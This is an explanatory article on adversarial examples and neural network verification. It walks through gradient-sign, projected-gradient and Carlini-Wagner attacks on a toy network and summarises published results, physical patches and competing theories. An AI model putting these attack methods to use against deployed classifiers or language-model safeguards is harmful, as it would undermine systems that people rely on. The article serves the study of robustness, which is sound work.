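# Neural network verification and adversarial examples as safety research in industry labs

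## Neural networks, specifications and worst-case failure

A neural network is a program that gets its behaviour mostly from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside it, often millions or more, until it gives the right answers on those examples. Developers then check the network on a test set, which contains examples not used in training. An adversarial example is an input, often an ordinary one with slight changes, that makes a network fail despite this testing. Researchers usually find such inputs by deliberate search. Neural network verification is the attempt to prove that a network does not fail on any input within a stated set. Both subjects concern what people can know about a network's behaviour on inputs that nobody has tested.

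AI companies treat this as a safety question largely because of scale. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at the AI company Anthropic, compare the hundreds or thousands of queries in a typical evaluation with the billions that deployed language models process every day. Even one answer containing a working recipe for a dangerous chemical may be too many. Google DeepMind gave a related reason in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). Careful human oversight is expensive, so a company can apply it to only a small share of what a system does. That will probably prevent harm in the average case but need not prevent rare failures, so DeepMind considers robustness necessary for safety. DeepMind already had a research programme on robust and verified networks in 2019, and Anthropic lists adversarial robustness among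 the problems it wants safety researchers to work on. Whether this work deserves to be called safety research is harder to say, and depends on what an attack or a proof establishes.

### What a classifier computes

Much of this research concerns classifiers, which are functions that take in a list of numbers and return a score for each class. For a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image of a handwritten digit, the input is 784 brightness values and the output is ten scores. The classifier's answer is the digit with the highest score. In *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*, Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot describe what a learning algorithm produces as an approximation of the true mapping from inputs to outputs. An approximation can be excellent on the training examples but poor on some inputs between them.

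Inside the function sit layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its incoming numbers by weights, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. The usual choice in verification research is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

The rectified linear unit (ReLU) leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinear function like this, the layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, and the network could learn very little. A network that uses ReLUs computes a function whose graph is made of flat pieces that meet at creases.

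A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is small enough to work through by hand, and it will serve as the example from here on. Call its classes A and B, and let the scores be

score of A = ReLU(x1 + x2) + 0.5

score of B = ReLU(x1 − x2)

Suppose the input is (0.3, 0) and the right answer is A. Then A scores 0.8 and B scores 0.3, and the network is correct. The useful number is the gap between them, the margin: the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class. When the margin is negative, the answer is wrong. Here

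m(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2) + 0.5

and m(0.3, 0) = 0.5. (The sign is a matter of convention. In *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) the subtraction runs the other way, and a negative number is the good outcome.)

The gradient of a function is its list of slopes, one for each input, which measure how fast the output changes as that input alone changes. Near (0.3, 0), both ReLUs receive positive numbers and leave them unchanged, so the margin is (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) + 0.5, which simplifies to 2·x2 + 0.5. The gradient is therefore (0, 2). A small change to x1 has no effect on the margin, and raising x2 by 0.01 raises it by 0.02. The slopes are different past a crease, where one of the two sums turns negative.

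Training applies the same tool to the weights instead of the inputs. The developer chooses a loss, a number that is large when the scores are wrong on the training examples. Gradient descent computes the slope of the loss with respect to every weight, moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. The standard loss is an average over the training examples, so the procedure uses no other inputs.

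### Average case and worst case

Accuracy on a test set is also an average. It is a good estimate of the probability that the margin is positive for an input drawn at random from the same source as the test examples. The worst case is the smallest value the margin takes anywhere in some set of inputs, and it can be negative even when accuracy is 99.99 percent.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives an example. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million is likely to get a chat model to comply with a request that it should refuse. A test set of a million prompts has only about a 1 percent chance of containing such a prompt, but ten billion prompts in deployment will contain about a hundred. If the true failure rate is about 3/N, N random tests will still find no failures one time in twenty. A developer therefore needs about three hundred million tests without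 a failure to conclude with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than one in a hundred million.

Jones and colleagues tried to get round this by extrapolation. For each test query they measured the probability that the model's response shows the bad behaviour, which is often small but above zero even when the model usually refuses. They then fitted a straight line, on a suitably transformed scale, to the ten highest scores and extended it to larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. This improves on counting failures, but it works only if the test queries include the kinds of input that cause the worst failures in deployment. Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic, using the probability that a response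 begins with an offensive word as the score. The forecasts were too low for all eleven language models they tested.

An attacker also chooses inputs deliberately rather than at random. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) shows a photograph that a network labels a three-toed sloth with more than 99 percent confidence. After carefully calculated noise is added, the network labels it a race car with the same confidence. No pixel changes by more than 0.0078, which is two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file if brightness runs from 0 to 1. Random noise of that size would be very unlikely to change the label in this way.

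Worst-case failures can also occur without an attacker. The same DeepMind researchers describe software agents that navigate three-dimensional mazes as well as people do on average, but never reached the goal in certain surprisingly simple mazes. Random sampling almost never found a maze with a high failure rate, but a deliberate search did.

Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, explain the difference between testing and verification in terms of bounds. A tester who finds n failing inputs knows that there are at least n. For security, one wants an upper bound on the number of failing inputs, ideally zero, and more testing of the same sort does not provide it.

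### Saying what counts as a failure

None of this means much until somebody has said what a failure is. Kohli and colleagues take over the programmer's definition: a bug is any behaviour inconsistent with the specification. A specification is a precise statement of which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write the common form as a condition P on the input and a condition Q on the output:

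for every x, if P(x) is true, then Q(f(x)) is true

ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in the field, is an example of a network with natural specifications. The network takes as input the distance and angles between an aircraft and an intruder and the speed of each, five measurements in all, and gives the pilot one of five pieces of advice. The engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software wrote nine properties that the network should satisfy. One is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching.

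Images are less obliging, because nobody can write down in terms of pixels what a sloth is. The usual way out is to borrow the answer from a labelled example and require only that it stay the same nearby. In *FAME* (2026) the illustration is an image of a handwritten 7: the property holds if the score for 7 exceeds every other score on every permitted variation of the image. The collection of permitted variations is the perturbation set. Its size goes by the Greek letter ε (epsilon), and the most common way to measure it is the maximum norm:

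the largest of |x1′ − x1|, |x2′ − x2|, … is at most ε

Here x is the original input and x′ is the changed one. The rule limits how much each value may change, but all the values may change at once, in any combination. In the sloth and race car example, no value changes by more than 0.0078, though every pixel may change.

Goodfellow and Papernot acknowledge that the choice of this shape is somewhat arbitrary. Researchers use small neighbourhoods because people agree that everything in a small enough one belongs to the same class. The true region in which a picture still shows a sloth is presumably much larger and less regular, and nobody has a formula for it.

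A perturbation set is one part of a threat model, the stated assumptions about what an attacker knows, may change and wants. The US standards agency NIST (2025) sorts attacks along the same lines, with attackers ranging from those who have full knowledge of the system to those who can only send queries and see the replies. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that a defence needs a stated threat model so that experiments can test whether it works. Without one, the claim that it works is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. For instance, if the attacker may change anything, replacing the photograph of the sloth with one of a race car counts as a successful attack. Success rates measured under different threat models are also not comparable, a warning that the survey *Physical AI* (2026) repeats for robots.

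### Why the usual software methods fall short

Some of the ideas programmers have developed over decades of finding bugs carry over to neural networks, but their practices mostly do not.

Ordinary software testing relies heavily on the structure of the code. A programmer who writes a date routine knows that leap years follow a separate rule, tests one or two of them, and has good reason to believe that the others behave the same way. Tools can also report which lines of code the tests have never run. In a simple neural network classifier, every input goes through the same multiplications and additions, so a single test runs every line and the report is useless. When a test fails, there is no faulty line to correct. The developer can train the network further, but that changes the weights that all its other answers depend on.

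Testing every input is not practical either. If each pixel in a small 28-by-28 image can change by up to two brightness steps, as in the sloth picture, each pixel has at least three permitted values. The perturbation set of that one image therefore contains at least 3^784 images, or more than 10^374.

Proof, the other traditional method, needs a precise specification and a program with enough structure to reason about. The specification is often missing, and a learned network has no named parts or intermediate results with agreed meanings that a proof could use. Kohli and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this lack of structure and to the scale of the models, which already had hundreds of millions of parameters in 2019. NIST notes that formal proofs of security under stated conditions are common in cryptography, but that the widely used machine learning algorithms have no comparable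 proofs. Many defences are used because they appear to work.

Cordeiro and colleagues observe that robustness concerns every input near a given one, including those outside the data set, and conclude that a network cannot learn it from data alone. Someone has to state the property separately, and then train the network for it or check whether it holds.

For the small example network, the perturbation set around (0.3, 0) is the square where x1 lies between 0.3 − ε and 0.3 + ε and x2 lies between −ε and ε. The robustness question is whether m(x1, x2) is positive at every point of that square. Verification tools take the question in roughly this form, as bounds on the inputs and a condition on the outputs, and *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) sets out a formal language for it. The writer of a query normally asks for a counterexample, in this case a point in the square where m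 is zero or less. If no such point exists, the network is robust there.

With ε = 0.1, the margin is 0.7 at the corners (0.4, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.1), and 0.3 at the corners (0.4, −0.1) and (0.2, −0.1). All four results are good, but the square contains infinitely many other points. A proof has to cover all of them, while an attack searches them for a bad one.

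## What an adversarial example is and how one is found

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has chosen to make a network violate its specification. For a classifier that means a wrong answer, so the definition depends on somebody who can give the right one. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call this judge a labelling oracle. It is a function O that gives the true class of any input, or a "garbage" verdict if the input has none. If f(x′) is the network's answer for an input x′, then an adversarial example in the broad sense is any x′ that somebody has constructed so that

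f(x′) ≠ O(x′)

In practice the oracle is a person, and a search may go through thousands of candidates. Researchers therefore mostly use a narrower definition that borrows the original image's label. Start from an input x that the network classifies correctly. An adversarial example for x is then any x′ in its perturbation set for which

f(x′) ≠ f(x)

A computer can check this condition without human help. But a changed answer is wrong only if the true class stays the same throughout the perturbation set, and sometimes it does not.

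An ordinary test error fits neither definition, since it occurs by chance on an input that nobody constructed. The requirement that the network classify the original correctly also matters. Carlini and Wagner (2016) point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that if a classifier is only 80 percent accurate, an attacker who may aim for any wrong class needs no change for 20 percent of images.

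Distributional shift occurs when inputs begin to come from a different source. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a classifier trained on cats and dogs that receives a picture of a fish. Such failures can be common, but nobody chose the fish for its effect on the network. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) lists noise, distributional shift and deliberate attacks separately among the things a robust system has to withstand.

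### The first demonstrations

Christian Szegedy and colleagues, several of them at Google, reported adversarial examples for image-classifying networks in 2013. Carlini and Wagner describe their search as a compromise between two quantities: the distance from the original image, and the loss for a wrong class picked in advance. A general-purpose optimisation routine lowered the sum

c · (squared distance from x to x′) + loss of x′ for the wrong class

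while keeping every pixel within its valid range. The constant c sets how much closeness counts, and the researchers varied it to find the closest image that the network still got wrong.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) summarise the earlier findings in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the changes were too small for a person to see. Classifiers with a single layer of weights had the same weakness as deep networks. The strangest finding was that an image made to fool one network often fooled another with a different design or different training examples, which is known as transfer.

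Because adversarial examples can transfer between networks, an attacker who cannot look inside a network can train a substitute, create adversarial images that fool it, and use those images on the real target.

### One step along the gradient

The 2013 search was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, all then at Google, replaced it with one gradient calculation and one step. The idea is to pretend that the network is linear near the original input. Let g1, g2, … be the slopes of the margin at x, one for each input value, and let δ1, δ2, … be the changes that the attacker makes. For small changes,

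m(x + δ) ≈ m(x) + g1·δ1 + g2·δ2 + …

The attacker wants this sum as low as possible and may move each value by at most ε. No term affects any other, so the attacker can minimise them one at a time. If a slope is positive, the best change is −ε; if it is negative, the best change is +ε. All of this fits in one line:

x′ = x − ε · sign(gradient of m)

where sign turns every positive number into 1 and every negative number into −1, and leaves zero alone. The predicted fall in the margin is ε·(|g1| + |g2| + …). Goodfellow and colleagues use the training loss instead of the margin. The loss goes up when the margin goes down, so their formula has a plus sign. They named it the fast gradient sign method. It costs about as much as one step of training.

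The method uses the signs of the gradient because the maximum norm lets every value change by the full amount allowed. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, also describes a variant that steps along the gradient itself.

On the example network from the previous section, the gradient of the margin at (0.3, 0) is (0, 2). Its sign is (0, 1), so the attack leaves x1 alone and lowers x2 by ε. With ε = 0.3 it arrives at (0.3, −0.3), where

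m = ReLU(0) − ReLU(0.6) + 0.5 = −0.1

The network now answers B, which is wrong. The attack has found an adversarial example.

With ε = 0.2, the attack reaches (0.3, −0.2), where m = 0.1 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.1, so the answer is still A. This doesn't prove that the answer is A for the other inputs in the square, because the attack evaluated the margin at only one new point.

The method was very effective on real networks. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. That is a large change, but MNIST pixels are essentially ink or no ink, and people can still read the altered digits easily. The attacked networks included maxout networks, a deep design related to ReLU networks.

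| Classifier and data | ε | Error rate under attack | Average confidence in the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-layer classifier, MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network, MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The same kind of maxout network misclassifies about 1 percent of unaltered digits. For a linear classifier, the approximation is exact and the attack is the worst possible one. On a linear model that distinguishes 3s from 7s, the attack raised the error rate from 1.6 percent to 99 percent.

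The formula also explains why random noise of the same size has so little effect. Suppose all 784 slopes of a digit classifier are equally large. An attacker who chooses every sign can make all 784 contributions push the same way. With random signs, most of them cancel, and the typical total is only as large as 28 contributions (the square root of 784) and is as likely to help the correct class as to hurt it. Training a network on noisy images does not help much either. Goodfellow and colleagues trained two maxout networks on digits with random noise of up to ε in each pixel, and these still misclassified 86.2 and 90.4 percent of the gradient sign examples.

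They also measured transfer by training twelve maxout networks from different random starting points and combining their predictions. The combined group misclassified 91.1 percent of the examples built against all twelve networks and 87.9 percent of those built against only one. Separate models even tend to make the same mistake. When a maxout network and a single-layer classifier both misclassified an image, they picked the same wrong class 84.6 percent of the time.

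### Many small steps

One long step relies on slopes measured at the starting point, which may be out of date by the end of the step. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, took many short steps instead. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated the search as a standard optimisation problem, finding the highest loss anywhere in the perturbation set, and applied a standard method, projected gradient descent. In terms of the margin, the method works as follows.

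1. Start at the original input, or at a random point in the perturbation set.
2. Compute the gradient of the margin at the current point.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction that lowers the margin.
4. Project: if any value is now more than ε from where it started, move it back to the nearest permitted value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then perhaps begin again from another random point.

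The example network shows the difference if ε is 0.5, so that x1 may lie between −0.2 and 0.8 and x2 between −0.5 and 0.5. The single long step ends at (0.3, −0.5), where the margin is −0.3. With α = 0.2, projected gradient descent takes this path:

| Point | Margin | Gradient there | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0) | 0.5 | (0, 2) | lower x2 by 0.2 |
| (0.3, −0.2) | 0.1 | (0, 2) | lower x2 by 0.2 |
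| (0.3, −0.4) | −0.2 | (−1, 1) | raise x1 and lower x2 by 0.2, then project x2 from −0.6 to −0.5 |
| (0.5, −0.5) | −0.5 | | |

Between the second point and the third, x1 + x2 turns negative, so the first ReLU outputs zero. From there on, raising x1 lowers the margin. The single long step could not use this because the margin's slope with respect to x1 was zero at (0.3, 0).

Random starting points matter because gradients can vanish. At (−0.2, 0), which is also in the square, both ReLUs output zero and the gradient is (0, 0). A run that starts there never moves, so anyone who tried only that run would conclude that the network was safe.

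The method is not guaranteed to reach the worst point. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at widely separated points, but their final losses were similar, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated worse points might exist.

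The effort put into an attack still affects accuracy. They trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist such attacks, then attacked it with changes of up to 8 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. Its accuracy was 87.3 percent on unaltered images, 56.1 percent after the one-step attack, 50.0 percent after seven steps and 45.8 percent after twenty. Robust accuracy therefore depends on both the network and the attack, and a stronger attack can only lower it.

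### The smallest change that works

The gradient sign attacks fix ε and look for a failure. Carlini and Wagner went back to the 2013 question of how small a change can be and still produce a chosen wrong answer, and they got much better answers. Their main improvement was to the quantity that the search lowers. Where Szegedy and colleagues had the loss, they put the gap between the highest score of any other class and the score of the target class, and counted it as zero once the target class was ahead. With two classes that gap is just the margin, and the search becomes

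minimise (squared distance from x to x′) + c · max(m(x′), 0)

On the example network, lowering x2 by t adds t² to the distance term and reduces the margin to 0.5 − 2t. With c = 0.1, the total is lowest at t = 0.1, where the margin is still 0.3, so the attack fails. With c = 0.25, it is lowest at t = 0.25, where the margin is exactly zero. A larger c gives the same point, because the second term cannot go below zero. The closest failing input is (0.3, −0.25), so the one-step attack with ε = 0.3 moved the input further than necessary.

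They tried seven objectives of this kind, and the worst produced changes three times as large as the best. The worst was the usual training loss, which earlier researchers had mostly used. This loss is almost flat where the network is confident and steep near the wrong class, so no single value of c suits the whole search. A search that starts on the flat part may never make progress.

Two smaller refinements keep the result a valid image. Pixels must stay between 0 and 1, so the researchers rewrote each pixel as a smooth function whose output always falls in that range, and searched over the function's input instead. Image files also store brightness in whole steps, and rounding to those steps can undo a very small attack, so they added a final search over rounded images.

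They built versions of their attack for three measures of the change's size: the number of altered pixels, the ordinary straight-line distance, and the largest change to any pixel. For the first two, their attacks needed changes between two and ten times smaller than the best earlier ones. For the third, the improvement over repeated gradient sign steps was modest. On MNIST, with randomly chosen target classes, the average change was 0.16, compared with 0.19. The one-step gradient sign attack reached the chosen class in only 42 percent of cases, even when they picked the best ε for each image. On ImageNet, they could get any label they chose by changing only the last bit of each pixel.

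Carlini and Wagner also explain that a successful attack gives an upper bound on robustness, because the smallest harmful change can be no larger than the one the attack found. If the attack is weak, the bound may be far too high to be useful. They showed this by defeating a well-regarded defence that had stopped nearly all earlier attacks.

### Hard cases for the definition

Under the narrow definition, a network passes if its answer stays the same when the input changes slightly. But a slight change can also change the correct answer. Tramèr and colleagues show a handwritten 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 pixels change. A network that still answers 3 passes but is wrong. The researchers call such inputs invariance-based adversarial examples, because the network fails by ignoring a change that matters.

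To see how often this happens within the usual limits, they altered MNIST digits to resemble the nearest digit of another class and asked 40 people to label the results. With ε = 0.3, at least 70 percent of the people agreed on a new label for 21 of 100 images. With ε = 0.4, they did so for 37. When one of the researchers edited images by hand within the same limit, 88 percent of the images changed class.

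They then tested a network with a proof that, for 87 percent of the test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel alters the network's correct answer. The network agreed with the human labels on only 63 percent of the automatically altered images (the paper's introduction gives 60) and on 12 percent of the hand-edited ones, which is about what guessing would achieve. The proof is sound, but the specification was at fault because it required the same answer for pictures of different digits.

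The obvious fix is a smaller ε, and nobody would dispute the true class of the altered sloth picture. How large ε can safely be depends on the image. Tramèr and colleagues cite a case in photographs where 16 of the 255 steps are enough to make a cat look like a shower curtain print. There is also an upper limit for all images. Mądry and colleagues note that if every pixel may move by more than half the brightness range, an attacker can turn any picture plain grey, so an earlier report of 70 percent accuracy at ε = 0.7 showed only that the attack was weak.

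A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect one, which always puts images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, is as hard as classifying perfectly. With such a distance, one could label any new image by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

With physical objects, the attacker no longer controls the exact pixel values that reach the network. Kurakin and colleagues printed altered ImageNet photographs on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and gave the cropped images to the classifier. In one experiment, a one-step attack that changed pixels by up to 16 brightness levels reduced accuracy on the photographs to 36.4 percent, compared with 79.8 percent for printed originals. Accuracy on the altered digital files was 36.3 percent, so printing and photographing them did not weaken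 the attack. A subtler multi-step attack lost most of its effect in the same process, with accuracy rising from 1.0 percent on the files to 60.0 percent on the photographs.

*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) solves this by searching for a change that works on average over many simulated viewpoints and conditions, and extends the attack to three-dimensional objects. The same paper describes eyeglass frames that fool face recognition and an adversarial patch, a small printed image that makes a classifier report a chosen class when somebody places it in a scene. Patches and glasses are plainly visible and change a few pixels by a large amount, so they lie far outside a small maximum-norm perturbation set. They still count as adversarial examples under the broad definition, because a person looking at the scene gives the same label as before.

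Some attacks do not start from an original input. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of random noise to a maxout network trained on digits, and for 98.35 percent of them it put the probability of some digit above one half. No digit is correct for these images, so whether this is a failure depends on whether the specification gives the network a way to decline to choose one. Researchers differ on what counts as an adversarial example. Carlini and Wagner hold that voice commands disguised as noise are, strictly speaking, not adversarial examples, because they do not resemble the original recording.

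The broad definition has no such condition, and Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, tried to set up a contest based on it. All but one worked at Google Brain, and the other was at OpenAI. They argued that a defence against small pixel changes does not protect a network from an attacker who slightly rotates the picture. Defenders would submit a classifier that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers would get its full code and weights and could send in any image. An attack would win if every human judge agreed that the picture was unambiguously one of the two and the classifier confidently gave the other. A classifier could abstain on strange images, but one that abstained on more than a fifth of ordinary images could not enter. The first defence to survive 90 days would take half the prize money.

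This removes ε from the definition but brings back human judgment. Judges must look at every attempted attack, and the task must be one on which people reliably agree, which is why the organisers chose birds and bicycles. Jailbreaks of language models also fall under the broad definition, since attackers may write whatever they like.

The organisers wanted defenders to beat three fixed attacks in a warm-up before the full contest began. A copy of the project's page on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, shows that in April 2020 the organisers were still checking the latest submission that claimed to have done so, and the full contest had not yet opened.

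## Why accurate networks fail on slightly changed inputs

Researchers largely agree on how to find adversarial examples, but not on why accurate networks have them. A good explanation has to account for why tiny changes can fool a network when random changes of the same size rarely do, and why an image that fools one network often fools another. The cause also affects which fixes are likely to work. More data should help if the cause is a shortage of training data, but better training of the usual kind may not solve the problem if networks fail because they use patterns that really do predict the answer.

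### Many tiny changes and one large sum

An early guess was that deep networks are too irregular, with pockets of wrong answers scattered among the right ones. Goodfellow and colleagues argued nearly the opposite: networks behave too much like linear functions, which are just weighted sums of their inputs. If such a sum has n inputs and weights of average size w, an attacker who moves every input by ε in the harmful direction changes the score by

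ε · w · n

If each of 1,000 inputs has a weight of size 0.1 and changes by 0.01, the score moves by 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1. With ten inputs, the score moves by only 0.01, because there are a hundredth as many changes of the same size.

Real networks are not linear, but their designers choose units such as the ReLU partly because nearly linear functions are easier to train. The main evidence that this near-linearity makes networks vulnerable is the success of the fast gradient sign method, which relies on it. Linearity also explains why single-layer classifiers, which have no complicated internal structure, have the same weakness.

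The formula leaves out the size of the original score. Suppose every input is 0.5 and pushes the score in the same direction. A thousand inputs then give a score of 50, ten give a score of 0.5, and the attack changes both scores by 2 percent. Extra inputs therefore help the attacker only if the inputs' contributions to the score mostly cancel in an ordinary image, while the attack's contributions add up. In *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), Tanay and Griffin call the formal argument for linearity unconvincing and identify classes of images on which linear models do not have the problem.

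One explanation concerns where the boundary between classes lies. Real images occupy a thin sheet within the space of all possible images, and a boundary can separate the classes on that sheet perfectly while running very close to it. In a toy example, x2 is always zero in the data, class A has x1 = 1, and class B has x1 = −1. The rule "answer A if x1 is positive" classifies the data perfectly, and only a change of 1 or more can make it fail. The rule "answer A if x1 + 100·x2 is positive" is just as accurate on the data, but lowering x2 by 0.011 changes its answer for a class A point to B.

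In the linear models that Tanay and Griffin study, a strong penalty on large weights during training (regularisation) prevents this kind of tilt. A weak penalty lets the boundary tilt to fit chance patterns in the training data. On this view, adversarial examples are a form of overfitting. But Goodfellow and colleagues found that common remedies for overfitting, such as averaging several models, did not make deep networks much less vulnerable.

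### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the fragile patterns are not accidents at all. A feature, in their sense, is any function that turns an image into a number, such as how furry it looks. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if it tends to point to the right class:

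average of y · f(x) > 0

It is robust if this remains true when an attacker picks the worst change δ in the perturbation set for every image:

average of (smallest value of y · f(x + δ)) > 0

Some features may be useful to a network but fragile, meaning that a small change to the input can reverse them. Ordinary training encourages a network to use any useful feature, including ones that people cannot see. An attack can then succeed by reversing the fragile ones.

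To test this, the MIT team built a training set in which only fragile features could help:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.
2. For each training image, pick a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that sends every class to another one.
3. Change the image slightly so that the network answers with the target class, and relabel the image with that class. To a person, a picture of a dog now carries the label "cat".
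4. Train a new network from scratch on these images and labels alone.
5. Test it on ordinary, unaltered images with their correct labels.

The new network did much better on CIFAR-10 than the 10 percent expected from guessing, and a network trained in the same way on a simplified version of ImageNet also did much better than guessing. If the small changes were meaningless noise, neither network should have done better than guessing.

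| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images | Accuracy on ordinary test images, simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, labels shifted by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row gives the strongest evidence. When the labels are shifted, everything a person can see in the picture points to the wrong answer, so a network that relied on visible features would do worse than chance. The fragile features must therefore have carried real information about the class.

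The same idea may explain transfer, since networks that learn from similar data tend to pick up similar fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the shifted data set, and the original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from it.

The journal Distill published several replies. In *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), Goh, then at OpenAI, worried that the alterations might contain faint traces of robust features. Goh trained a linear classifier that could use only provably robust features. It reached 23.5 percent on the random-label set, so leaked robust features explain some of that result. On the shifted set it reached 6.81 percent, below chance, and Goh concluded that this experiment provides stronger evidence.

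Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, used unaltered images. He briefly trained a network to 63.1 percent test accuracy, then kept only the 18,768 training images it misclassified, labeled with its wrong answers. A new network trained only on those images scored 49.7 percent on the normal test. Wallace interprets this as the labels leaking information about the first network, which the second partly reconstructs. Ilyas and colleagues replied that this restates their own hypothesis. If the first network associates green backgrounds with frogs and mislabels a horse on grass as a frog, a second network trained on that mistake still learns a useful association.

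*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) posed the most serious challenge. Nakkiran searched for images that fool one network while ten similar networks keep giving the right answer. The attack succeeded 98.6 percent of the time, but its images fooled a newly trained network in only 0.8 percent of cases, compared with 52.1 percent for standard projected gradient descent. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with these images, the new network scored 2.5 percent on ordinary test images, suggesting that these adversarial examples contain nothing useful to learn.

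Nakkiran also built a problem with no fragile features. Each image is almost entirely black or almost entirely white, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. A simple rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, but a network trained until it also fit the wrong labels changed its classification when pixels shifted by 0.01. The same network was robust after one pass through the data.

Ilyas and colleagues accepted that some adversarial examples come from useful features and others do not, and said they had never claimed otherwise. Their thesis requires only that the first kind exists, because fixing the second kind will not remove it. Researchers are still trying to separate the two. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) proposes a measure for identifying attacks that neither add nor remove fragile features.

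### Geometry and errors in random noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues at Google Brain (2019) asked whether it is surprising that adversarial examples lie so close to ordinary images. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* starts from the fact that classifiers make mistakes on images with random noise. In high dimensions, even a small error rate on noisy images means that some misclassified images should be expected close to the original.

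Suppose the noise adds to each of n pixel values a random amount with standard deviation σ, and a linear classifier gets a fraction μ of the noisy copies wrong. The distance from the clean image to the nearest error is then

d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on the standard bell curve that has a fraction μ of the curve below it. For an error rate of 1 percent that point is about −2.33, so with σ = 0.1 the nearest error lies at a straight-line distance of 0.23. The number of pixels does not appear in the formula. It does affect how far away the noisy copies are, because their typical distance is σ·√n. With three inputs this is 0.17. With the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image it is 5.54, more than twenty times the distance to the nearest error. An error rate of 1 percent among distant noisy copies thus implies a mistake right next to the clean image.

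Networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues measured how far networks depart from the formula. For several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, they found the noise level at which 1 percent of an image's noisy copies are misclassified and compared it with the distance to the nearest error an attack could find. Most images lay close to the linear prediction. In one example, a network misclassified 0.1 percent of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. The formula predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189.

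They also apply a theorem that holds for every classifier, linear or not. If the error rate in the noise is μ, at least half of the noisy images lie within −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. Removing adversarial examples around noisy images therefore requires removing nearly all errors in noise. However, the theorem does not cover the clean image itself. In one exception, an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against attacks resisted small deliberate changes but was no better in random noise. The account also does not explain why networks make mistakes in noise that people do not.

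Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a possible reason. They estimate the number of independent directions in which the images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90 percent confidence vary. Photographs of cats vary in roughly 10 to 20 directions, depending on the method. The images that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network confidently calls cats vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, and most of them look like noise. A set that large comes close to every point in the space, so a small change to any picture of a dog can produce an image that the network confidently calls a cat.

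In a simplified model that treats the set as an ellipsoid, the expected squared distance from a random point to the set falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid's dimension grows to fill the space. The squared distance between two random points is about 512. Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 networks, and the more robust ones did have lower-dimensional sets. Even the most robust had sets with about 250 dimensions, and random samples from these sets looked like recognisable animals only for a few classes with the lowest dimensions.

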